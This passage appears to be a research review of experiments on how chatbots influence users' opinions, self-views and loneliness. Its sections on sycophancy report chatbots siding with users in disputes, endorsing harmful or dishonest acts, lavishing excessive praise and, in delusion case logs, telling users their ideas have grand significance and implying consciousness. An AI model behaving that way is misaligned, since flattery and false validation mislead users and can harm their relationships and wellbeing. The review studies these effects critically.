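Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, again used the invented disease. People classified 60 tissue samples with a biased AI's help and then 25 alone. Telling them the AI was wrong 20% of the time protected them better than telling them it was right 80% of the time, although the two statements are equivalent. A general warning about errors and bias also reduced how much bias they picked up. But people who read the warning and used the AI still made more errors than people who worked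 without the AI.

Warnings may have helped here and not with autocomplete because people can easily recognise when a chatbot is arguing for a position, and a person who has been warned can argue back. The diagnosis task had clear rules, so a suspicious person could check the AI's answer. Autocompleted text appears in the middle of the writer's own, so the writer may see nothing obvious to resist. This is a guess, because the studies also differed in their wording and subjects. Giving the same warning to users of a chatbot and of a writing assistant would test it directly.

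A warning may also make people less receptive to a model when it is right. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) tested how well ChatGPT could correct people's mistaken beliefs. A short message suggesting that ChatGPT was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28%. Orchinik and Rand found no clear fall in people's general trust in AI, but they did not test whether their warning made accurate arguments less persuasive.

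### Biases that models have by default

In the writing and persuasion experiments so far, someone told the model to take a side. A stronger test of the loop would start with a bias that a widely used model shows without being told to, and measure whether it carries over into the user's judgement. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this test.

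Researchers had 1,912 Americans read about two events, a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some people read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by GPT-4o, which the researchers had told either just to write as a historian and teacher or to slant the summary in a liberal or conservative direction. All the summaries were factually accurate. After each one, people answered questions about related issues today, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

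| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summaries moved opinion by a tenth of a point, about half as much as the deliberately liberal ones. Shu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o tended to frame a wide range of similar events in a liberal way, not just these two.

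The effect is small, and the evidence for it is not very strong. In separate analyses of liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default summaries made no detectable difference in any group. Wikipedia is also an imperfect standard of neutrality, so the result shows that the two sources influence readers differently, but not which one is biased. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may have a different slant or less of one.

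*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) studied framing, which is closer to the biases psychologists measure. When models summarised product reviews and news interviews, 26% of the summaries had a different tone from the original, for example positive instead of neutral. The researchers then had 70 people read either original reviews or summaries of them. People said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and in 52% after reading the original, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*

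That is a large difference, but the researchers had picked examples in which the tone changed drastically, such as from negative to positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports how often each kind of change occurred with four small or old models. Only about 1% to 2% of their summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. The experiment shows that a change in tone can affect a decision, but not that summaries usually make people more likely to buy.

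A model's default habits can also affect people who never use it. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues and then edit versions written for them by Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. Although the models weren't told to exaggerate, readers who didn't know AI was involved thought the writers held more extreme opinions, by 4.5 points out of 100, and were more confident, by 7.8 points.

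Most writers said they did not want to seem more extreme. Yet they preferred the AI's paragraph 63% of the time and edited it only 23% of the time. A warning about such distortions did not change either behavior in a second group of writers. Selecting the AI draft that best preserved the writer's position cut the exaggeration by about half, but also made writers less likely to prefer the AI's version.

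In a further experiment with 7,996 readers, the AI's paragraphs changed opinions by 1.4 points more than the human ones. The difference was 2.9 points where the AI had most altered the impression of the writer, and there was no clear difference where it had altered that impression least. Röttger and colleagues take this as a sign that distortion makes the writing more persuasive. But the AI altered the impression most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so the larger difference could also reflect how unpersuasive those paragraphs were. The experiment also did not measure whether the writers adopted the stronger opinions they had approved.

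All of these studies measured opinions about the subject of the text, usually straight after people had read it. In the experiments with faces and tissue samples, by contrast, people carried a bias over to new cases that they judged on their own. None of the experiments described here started with a language model's default bias and then tested how people judged new cases without the model. The models' tendency to advise against action in moral dilemmas would be a good bias to test this way. Some people could discuss several dilemmas with an ordinary chatbot and others with a person, and then both groups could judge new dilemmas alone.

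### A search for borrowed bias outside the laboratory

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) looked for the effect on Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 of its questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A second chatbot's answer is therefore less independent of the first than a second person's would typically be, and users of different chatbots could pick up similar mistakes.

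Spiro compared the Metaculus crowd's forecasts before and after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, using 179 questions that were open at the time. The forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than expected from forecasters getting closer to the truth as news came in. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the models, so they have little reason to copy them. The timing is a bigger problem, because Spiro's "after" forecast was the first one made after 1 February 2023, when ChatGPT was about two months old and the three models whose influence he was testing for did not yet exist.

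## Experiments on how people see themselves after talking to a model

Researchers have also had people talk to a chatbot and then judge themselves. The chatbot might affect these judgements in at least two ways. It has a recognisable manner, usually cheerful and patient, and users might start to see themselves as more like it. It also tends to take the user's side, and people who are repeatedly told they are right may come to think better of themselves.

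### Twenty traits before and after a chat

Li and colleagues recruited Americans online, and 92 completed the study. Each person rated how well 20 traits described them, on sliders from 0 (not at all) to 100% (extremely). Twelve of the traits were desirable, such as generous and cheerful, and eight were undesirable, such as cranky and vain. The participants then talked to GPT-4o by text for 5 to 15 minutes and rated themselves again.

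The researchers told GPT-4o to chat naturally in short sentences and gave it no personality or other instructions. They randomly assigned half the participants to personal topics, such as what they would do if time and money were no object. The other half got impersonal topics, such as why cats are so popular on the internet.

The researchers also had GPT-4o rate itself on the 20 traits 100 times and averaged the results. It is disputed whether such ratings measure a personality, but the study used them only to describe how the chatbot came across. They described this well, correlating at 0.95 with the participants' average impression of GPT-4o.

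The researchers then measured how far each person was from GPT-4o by adding up the gaps on all 20 traits:

D = |s₁ − a₁| + |s₂ − a₂| + … + |s₂₀ − a₂₀|

Each s is the person's rating of themselves, each a is GPT-4o's rating of itself, and 100% counts as 1. Suppose Dana calls herself 60% cheerful and 30% cranky, while GPT-4o's ratings are about 79% and 13%. These two traits add 0.19 and 0.17 to her distance from GPT-4o. If she moves to 65% and 25% after the chat, they add 0.14 and 0.12, so her distance falls by 0.10.

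In the group with personal topics, the average distance fell from 4.188 to 3.832, a drop of 0.356 over 20 traits, or about 1.8 points per trait on a 100-point slider. In the group with impersonal topics, it fell from 4.545 to 4.384, or about 0.8 points per trait, which could be due to chance. The two drops differ by about one point per trait. If the topic had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time.

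People's ratings are not very steady even over 15 minutes. The changes between the first and second ratings, in either direction, added up to an average of 1.57 per person, or about 8 points per trait. The net movement towards GPT-4o, averaged over both groups, was only 0.25.

Of the 46 people who discussed personal topics, 33 (72%) said they noticed no change in how they saw themselves. Li and colleagues take this to mean that most people were unaware of the influence, but few people would notice a change of two points on a slider, whatever caused it.

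Longer conversations were associated with larger shifts, although the correlation was modest (0.25). Participants could stop at any time after the first five minutes and ten exchanges, so people who were enjoying themselves may have talked for longer. Enjoyment was also associated with larger shifts, so it could have caused both the shifts and the longer conversations.

### What else could have moved the ratings

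Li and colleagues modelled their procedure on an earlier study in which two people's views of themselves converged as they talked. Their experiment had no group that talked to a person, so the results can't show whether a chatbot has more or less influence than a stranger would.

They also had no group that skipped the conversation, which is a bigger problem. The personal topics included the participant's proudest accomplishment, their most treasured memory and what they were most grateful for. Someone who spends ten minutes on these topics may well feel more cheerful and less cranky, even without a chatbot. The group that talked about cats shows that filling in the form twice isn't enough to produce the whole effect, but it doesn't show what ten minutes of happy memories would do without a chatbot.

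GPT-4o also rated itself favorably, giving itself between 65% and 87% on every desirable trait and between 9% and 17% on every undesirable one. So if people feel a little better about themselves, their self-ratings will usually move closer to GPT-4o's, even if its personality has not influenced them.

The two explanations predict different changes only for traits on which people already rated themselves more favourably than GPT-4o rated itself. On average, people clearly did so for four traits: generous, organised, affectionate and loyal. These ratings should have fallen if people were coming to see themselves as more like GPT-4o, but risen if they were simply feeling better about themselves. The table lists these four traits below four others for which both explanations predict the same change. Its averages combine both groups.

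| Trait | GPT-4o | People before | People after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | 79.7 | 60.6 | 65.7 |
| Cheerful | 78.5 | 60.8 | 63.6 |
| Cranky | 13.3 | 32.3 | 26.1 |
| Stingy | 9.5 | 35.4 | 29.3 |
| Generous | 65.4 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| Organised | 68.1 | 74.4 | 75.0 |
| Affectionate | 65.6 | 69.5 | 68.7 |
| Loyal | 81.4 | 85.3 | 83.3 |

People's ratings rose on two of the four traits and fell on the other two, none by more than two points, so these averages favour neither explanation. Most of the shift was on traits where both explanations predict the same change. In particular, ratings fell on all eight undesirable traits, by an average of almost four points.

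Li and colleagues searched the conversations for the names of the traits and found them in only 13 of 1,919 turns. They conclude that direct comments by the chatbot on people's traits can't be the only cause of the shift. That seems right, but the search would have missed compliments that don't use those names, such as "What a thoughtful thing to do for your sister."

The participants also became more alike. Among those who discussed personal topics, the average distance between two people fell from 5.319 to 5.065, or about 1.3 points per trait. The researchers tested this on all 1,035 possible pairs of the 46 people, treating each pair as independent evidence. But each person belongs to 45 pairs, so a large change in one person's ratings affects 45 distances. The result is therefore much less certain than the test implies. The participants could also have become more alike simply because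 they all felt better about themselves, which would move their ratings toward the flattering ends of the sliders.

Li and colleagues describe their finding as a short-term shift rather than an enduring change. They think such shifts could accumulate over repeated conversations, as some research on human conversation suggests, but they measured people only once, right after the chat.

### A change that had gone by the next task

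Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, had a better comparison group and checked how long the change lasted. They measured people's values with a questionnaire that describes what somebody cares about and asks how much the respondent resembles that person. The 200 American participants read three real dilemmas, one at a time, and wrote advice for the person facing each one. One dilemma was whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay where a partner was happy. After writing each piece of advice, they answered a different third of the questionnaire.

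For the second dilemma only, 150 of them first discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models had instructions to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other 50 read a fixed AI-written text about the considerations in the dilemma.

The people who had talked to a model put more weight on personal interests relative to social ones than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, depending on the model (*d* from 0.37 to 0.51). It came mostly from higher ratings for achievement and power, while concern for other people hardly fell. By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

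The conversations took about four minutes longer than the reading, so some of the effect may come from extra time spent on the dilemma. Rahman and colleagues did not measure the models' own values or how much the models complimented people, so the study can't show why the ratings changed.

The study bears on whether a shared chatbot makes its users more alike. People moved in the same direction, but the researchers found no sign that they were converging on the same ranking of values. By the third dilemma, people differed less in how strongly they favoured some values over others, but they still favoured different ones. With only 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest convergence.

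### How human ratings can train a model to flatter

Chatbots tend to take the user's side, which is a form of sycophancy. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer or it's just them. The chatbot will probably say they are onto something, and it will probably say the same to someone who asks whether films are getting shorter. Sycophancy can even affect arithmetic. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* cites an experiment in which models became much worse at simple sums when the user claimed that 1 + 1 = 956446.

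One likely cause is the way developers use human ratings in post-training. Typically, a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score, r. A common formula for this is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Developers then train the chatbot to write answers that get high scores. Suppose two answers are equally accurate but only one agrees with the user, and raters choose that one 55% of the time (an invented figure). Its score will be 0.2 higher. A chatbot that only maximised its score would give the agreeable answer every time, not 55% of the time.

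In practice, developers limit how far this training can change the model, which weakens the effect. But a slight preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the chatbot. Similarly, the network that learned from people's judgements of faces had a much stronger bias towards "more sad" than the people did.

This can happen even if the raters don't want flattery. *Tool or Companion?* notes that training gives higher rewards to responses that people consider "empathic" or "warmer", and agreeing with someone is an easy way to seem warm.

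When comparing chatbots, people seem to prefer agreeable ones. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots. One supported the user's views, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Asked which they would most want to continue with, 54.6% chose the supportive one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely than others to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

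In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people rated an objective chatbot 3.66 out of 5 for respect on average, and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. Ratings of respect, satisfaction and trust did not clearly differ between the sycophantic versions and the ordinary chatbot. A developer who relied on these ratings would have little reason to make the ordinary chatbot more objective.

These results show that training on ratings could make a model sycophantic, but they don't measure how much of a model's sycophancy comes from that training. *Characterizing the spiral*, which discusses sycophancy's possible role in users' delusions, describes the link to human feedback as a hypothesis. A model could also have learned some of its sycophancy in pretraining, since people flatter each other in writing.

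### Who was right in a quarrel

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) examines how sycophancy affects people's judgement of their own conduct. The study first compared people with 11 models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models affirmed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did.

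On 3,027 general requests for advice, human replies endorsed the asker's actions 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher, but it charts each model by its difference from the human 39%, so the gap appears to be in percentage points. That would put the average model at about 87%. Both rates leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. A typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the requests, and it usually backed the user when it did.

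The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. They selected posts where the forum had decided that the writer did behave badly. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful, dishonest or illegal acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document.

*Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), a letter to *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, questions the comparison between models and people. Meng argues that highly rated online comments and expert responses may not reflect real social life, where "humans are also likely to behave sycophantically" (quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, a 2026 post on the blog Simanaitis Says).

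Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* (2026) that no single human standard is right, because people use a chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They had compared models with people who had no stake in the dispute because many users expect neutrality from an AI, and paid online workers gave similar results. They accept that friends and relatives might respond differently. Meng's objection therefore limits the claim that models are more sycophantic than people, which holds for comparisons with strangers but hasn't been tested with friends. The objection matters less for the experiments on users, which compared one chatbot reply with another.

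The three experiments involved 2,405 people in total. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the Reddit forum, on the side that most people there had thought wrong, and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight rounds. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were with the approving AI than with the disapproving one.

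| Experiment | People | In the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for people's own conflicts, perhaps because they knew much more about these and had already made up their minds. Still, a gap of a full point on a seven-point scale is large for one short conversation. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones.

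Neither the tone of the reply nor its label made a clear difference to these judgements. People trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Those who considered the adviser more objective were more strongly affected, and participants often called the approving AI "objective" or "fair". The approving replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, so some of the effect may come from this omission as well as from the approval.

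### The missing neutral chatbot

All three experiments compared an approving AI with a disapproving one, so the 1.04-point difference could mean that approval made people surer of themselves, that disapproval made them less sure, or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this. They had considered neutral replies but found that readers often took them as approval.

Ibrahim and colleagues, whose team included some of the same researchers, did use a neutral chatbot. In their experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with a sycophantic AI did not make people more likely to blame the other person, or worse at taking that person's perspective, than discussing it with a neutral AI did.

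The questions were different, since someone can feel more in the right without blaming the other person more. But the result suggests that at least part of the earlier effect came from the disapproving chatbot persuading people to reconsider. If so, a sycophantic chatbot may mainly leave people as self-righteous as they were, when a franker adviser would have changed their minds. The headlines focused instead on chatbots making people self-righteous.

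### Better than average

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) asked people how they compared with the average person on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Most people rate themselves above average on such traits, and a short conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants rate themselves even higher.

*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the three experiments, which involved 3,285 people. In the first, 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with the ordinary version, a version told to validate their opinions, or a version told to question those opinions. A control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The study of 20 traits lacked this kind of comparison, a harmless chat with the same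 model about something unrelated to the user's opinions. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and healthcare.

The sycophantic chatbots also made people's political opinions more extreme and more certain, while the questioning ones had the opposite effect. Yet people thought the sycophantic chatbots were unbiased and the questioning ones highly biased.

In the third experiment, some versions of the sycophantic chatbot supplied facts on the user's side, and others offered only validation, such as praise for the user's reasoning. The one-sided facts were the main reason people's opinions changed, and validation was the main reason they enjoyed the chat. Neither finding explains why people came to think more highly of their own intelligence or empathy. People who hear good arguments for what they already think may conclude that they must be clever.

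Ibrahim and colleagues tested for the same inflation in a three-week trial with 1,364 people and did not find it. Compared with participants who used a neutral AI, those who regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic one did not rate themselves clearly higher relative to the average person (*d* = 0.06). The estimate is precise enough that more than a small effect is unlikely. They rated themselves slightly higher relative to particular people in their lives (*d* = 0.11), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The sycophantic AI also did not make people less intellectually humble.

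Several differences between the studies could explain why their results conflict. People who have just argued about abortion may be more pleased when the model agrees with them than people who have asked for help with a daily habit. The boost might also be brief, like the change in values that had gone by the next task. Until someone runs both kinds of conversation with the same measures, the safest reading is that sycophancy can briefly raise people's general opinion of themselves, and that nobody has shown the effect building up.

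### Resembling the model or being praised by it

A chatbot could therefore change someone's self-concept by resemblance, as when a reserved person starts to feel outgoing after talking to a lively chatbot, or by approval, as when the chatbot tells that person that they handled a party well. The two could have opposite effects. A modest, anxious chatbot that praised its users should make them feel more anxious by resemblance and more confident by approval.

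The evidence on the effects of approval is stronger. Cheng's and Rathje's teams randomly assigned thousands of people to chatbots that differed in how much they sided with the user. Li and colleagues also review studies in which positive feedback from an AI improved people's view of themselves, while criticism from AI tools that assess faces, or from AI at work, made it worse.

The evidence for resemblance comes from 92 people who all talked to the same chatbot. Li and colleagues didn't vary its personality, so their study doesn't show whether a gloomier or less organised chatbot would have moved the ratings the other way. They suggest testing this. Without such a test, the chatbot's approval could explain their result, because GPT-4o may well have responded warmly when people described their proudest moments.

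Even the better-supported explanation combines two things. Most experimenters have varied whether the chatbot agrees with the user, and an agreeable chatbot usually hands out compliments as well. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats excessive praise as a separate fault and measures it as

excess praise = praise in the reply − praise that the situation warrants

"This is a superb first poem" might be fair praise for a nervous eight-year-old beginner but excessive for a professional. The measure of excessive praise takes account of who the user is and what they have said, and it identified replies that human readers considered excessive much better than an existing measure of social sycophancy did. Researchers could use it to build one chatbot that disagrees with people while praising them lavishly, and another that agrees with them without complimenting them.

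The evidence is strongest for the narrowest judgement, whether someone was right in a particular dispute. The evidence on self-concept more broadly consists of a shift of about two points on a slider and two studies with conflicting results.

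## Trials over weeks, surveys, interviews and case records

Most experiments on self-concept measured people minutes after a single conversation. Chatbot users tend to come back, so it matters whether a small shift in self-concept fades, persists or grows with repetition. Several teams have followed users for weeks or months, but nearly all measured loneliness, mood or attachment to the chatbot, which can change without any change in how people see themselves. The main exception is the three-week trial by Ibrahim's team, in which people who had regular sycophantic conversations did not end up with a clearly higher opinion of themselves.

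### One conversation compared with a month of them

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether effects build up. 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and another 1,506 people talked to it once and answered questions a month later. The researchers steered the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make five versions of the chatbot. The coldest was formal and distant, while the warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and tried to befriend the user. People got a version at random and discussed either personal matters or British policy debates.

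After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. The warm versions also improved people's mood more, but this benefit shrank too. Developers who train a model on ratings of single conversations would therefore overestimate how much people will enjoy its warmth a month later.

People grew more attached even as they felt less understood. Their sadness when conversations ended rose by about 2 points a week, and somewhat faster with the warm versions. Most of the rise came in the final week, when they were about to lose access, so it may have been more a reaction to the ending than a steady build-up.

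Some differences appeared only in the longer trial. After a month, people who had used a warm version scored 5.8 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future than those who had used a cold one, and 4.9 points higher on believing that AI really is conscious. A month after a single conversation, the gaps were 1.3 and 0.9 points, and either could be due to chance. A single conversation may have had an effect that wore off, so it isn't clear whether the effects of daily conversations add up or each conversation just renews the same small effect. Both measures concern attitudes to AI, and the trial didn't measure what people believed about themselves.

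Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of the daily users showed signs of dependency, meaning that they came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. Chance alone could produce that figure, because the researchers sorted people into four groups by whether wanting and liking each went up or down, and random changes would put about 25% in each group. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who used a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more fell into the dependency group.

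The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or general well-being after a month. People who discussed personal matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they were no worse off than people who had only one conversation, while the policy group was better off. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to one conversation or a month of them. Perhaps the personal conversations did no harm but took time that people could have spent on something more useful.

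A longer trial is under way. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Social Effects of AI Interaction* describes a plan to follow people for several months during 2026 to find out whether using AI changes how they see and treat other people.

### Trials that measured loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers assigned them to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations, by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it. None of these outcomes clearly depended on the type of conversation or voice.

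The instructions did change what people talked about. In a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same nine combinations, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen, but shifts preferences* (2026) classified 43% of conversations in the personal group as emotional support, compared with about 10% in the open-ended group and almost none in the non-personal group. So the lack of an effect on loneliness probably isn't because people ignored their instructions.

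Fang and colleagues found that people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Nobody assigned them to use it more, and someone having a lonely month has more reason to keep talking, so this result can't show that the extra use caused the worse outcomes.

A much larger French experiment did find harm. It had 12,365 participants, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, a working paper from the economics network CESifo, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of the participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days. The other half carried on as usual, which for some could include talking to AI about personal matters.

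According to the experiment's published plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), people rated their life satisfaction, their loneliness, and how happy and depressed they had felt the day before. On one loneliness scale, they reported how often they lacked companionship, felt left out or felt isolated. They also counted the lunches and dinners they had eaten alone in the past week and their meetings with friends or relatives. None of these questions is about self-understanding.

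After four weeks, the people assigned to talk to AI were lonelier, more depressed and less satisfied with life than the others, and they ate more dinners alone. Yet they rated their AI conversations as pleasant. As in the experiments on sycophancy, people's enjoyment of a conversation did not reliably indicate its effects.

A study this large can produce a clear result even when the effect is small. The researchers planned for about 8,000 people to finish, enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to above about 52% of it. But the analysis counts everyone assigned to talk to AI, including those who rarely did, so the effect on those who talked to it more could be larger. If, hypothetically, an average effect of 0.06 came entirely from 60% of the group, the effect on those people would average 0.10.

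In their plan, the researchers considered that the conversations might help someone work through a problem or encourage them to dwell on it, and might make it easier to face other people or replace contact with them. A chatbot that takes the user's side in a quarrel might also strengthen the grievance and make reconciliation less likely. Fréget told Fortune that some conversations may "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination", but the researchers couldn't check this because they never saw the conversations.

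They also had no group that spent the same time thinking about personal matters without AI. If 28 days of writing about one's worries in a notebook had the same effect, the chatbot would not be the cause. A smaller experiment suggests that this comparison matters. PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* describes how Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia had first-semester students spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student every day, messaging a chatbot or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted another student and by about 2% in both other groups, according to The Star's *Lonely?* (2026). That article's headline says that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier", but loneliness did not rise in the chatbot group.

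Li suspects that chatbots lack reciprocity, because the user can never give something back. That is plausible, but a fellow student also lives nearby and might become a friend. Texting a kind stranger in another country would better test whether reciprocity is what matters.

### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can also study regular users by taking the chatbot away. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*). A browser extension blocked the major AI websites. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, and only 3.2% of their earlier conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection.

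Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. The two-week group also saw more people in person, though their mood did not clearly change. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked an AI. If that explains the result, a chatbot could make someone lonelier without discussing their feelings, by answering practical questions they would otherwise have asked a neighbour.

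The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the break, at 0.16 standard deviations. By then, the two-week group also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations each. Of everything measured in these trials, these two feelings are the closest to self-concept. But going two weeks without a tool they use every day may itself have made people feel competent, regardless of how the tool had affected them.

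There are other reasons for caution. Dolan (2026) points out in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing* that the researchers designed the study to detect effects of at least 0.30 standard deviations, and that their main analysis departed from the plan they had registered, though the planned analysis gave similar estimates. The later results also come only from participants who were still answering, 76% of the two-week group and 66% of the one-day group.

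The trials seem to disagree, but they made different comparisons.

| Trial | What the researchers compared | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Types of ChatGPT conversation and voice | No clear difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm and cold chatbots | No clear difference, on a score that also covered social contact |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations and usual habits | Higher with the conversations |
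| Students, in The Star | A chatbot, a fellow student and a journal | Fell most with the fellow student |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks and one day without AI | Lower after two weeks without AI |

The first two trials compared one kind of chatbot use with another, so they would not show it if every kind made people slightly lonelier. The French and American experiments compared more AI use with less, and both found more loneliness with more use. These results are compatible with those of the first two trials, and suggest that how much people use AI may matter more than how friendly it is, though the effect seems to be small.

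### What surveys can show about cause

Surveys can follow people for longer and record the habits they choose for themselves. In a German survey of nearly 3,300 adults, people who regularly chatted with AI about everyday life were often lonelier and more isolated than those who didn't (Bükow, 2025, *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered*). The loneliness could be a cause or a result of the chatting.

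Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn tried to separate these possibilities by surveying the same people repeatedly. Over a year, 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia answered at least one of four surveys (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). In each survey, between 26% and 30% said they had used chatbots for social purposes, such as company or advice on life decisions.

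People who felt more emotionally isolated in one survey tended to report more social chatbot use four months later, and people who reported more of that use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. Loneliness seems to lead people to use chatbots, which in turn seem to make them lonelier.

But the order of events doesn't establish the cause. Suppose a nurse moves to night shifts in March. She can't ring her friends at 3 a.m., so by May she is talking to a chatbot. Her friends gradually stop inviting her out, and by September she feels isolated. In the survey, her chatbot use would come before her isolation, although the night shifts caused both. Folk and Dunn asked about major events such as breakups and moving house, but no list could cover everything that might make someone withdraw.

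When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, people with less of it still turned to chatbots more, but chatbot use no longer predicted a later fall in connection. The evidence that less connected people turn to chatbots is therefore more convincing than the evidence that chatbot use leaves people less connected. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

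### Records of delusional conversations

Averages in a trial can hide severe effects on a few people. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 19 people whose conversations with chatbots had gone badly wrong. The logs are directly relevant to self-concept because many of the users came to see themselves as extraordinary. Nine developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and four felt that they had supernatural powers. One tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. One of the 19 died by suicide, and others suffered serious harm to their relationships and careers.

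The researchers found the records by advertising for people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them, through the Human Line Project, which supports such people, and through referrals from journalists. The records contained 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so the researchers had a Gemini model check them for 28 features. On a test sample of 560 messages, it agreed with the majority of human readers 78% of the time.

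The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". In 21.2% of their messages, the chatbots implied that they were conscious or had feelings. More than 45% of all messages, from users and chatbots together, showed signs of delusion, which include these claims and direct endorsement of implausible beliefs.

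The paper puts the share of chatbot messages with some form of sycophancy at more than 70% in one passage and more than 80% in another. Both figures include messages in which the chatbot showed understanding by summarising what the user had said. A good therapist does this too, so the figure for grand significance is better evidence that the chatbots encouraged an inflated view of the user.

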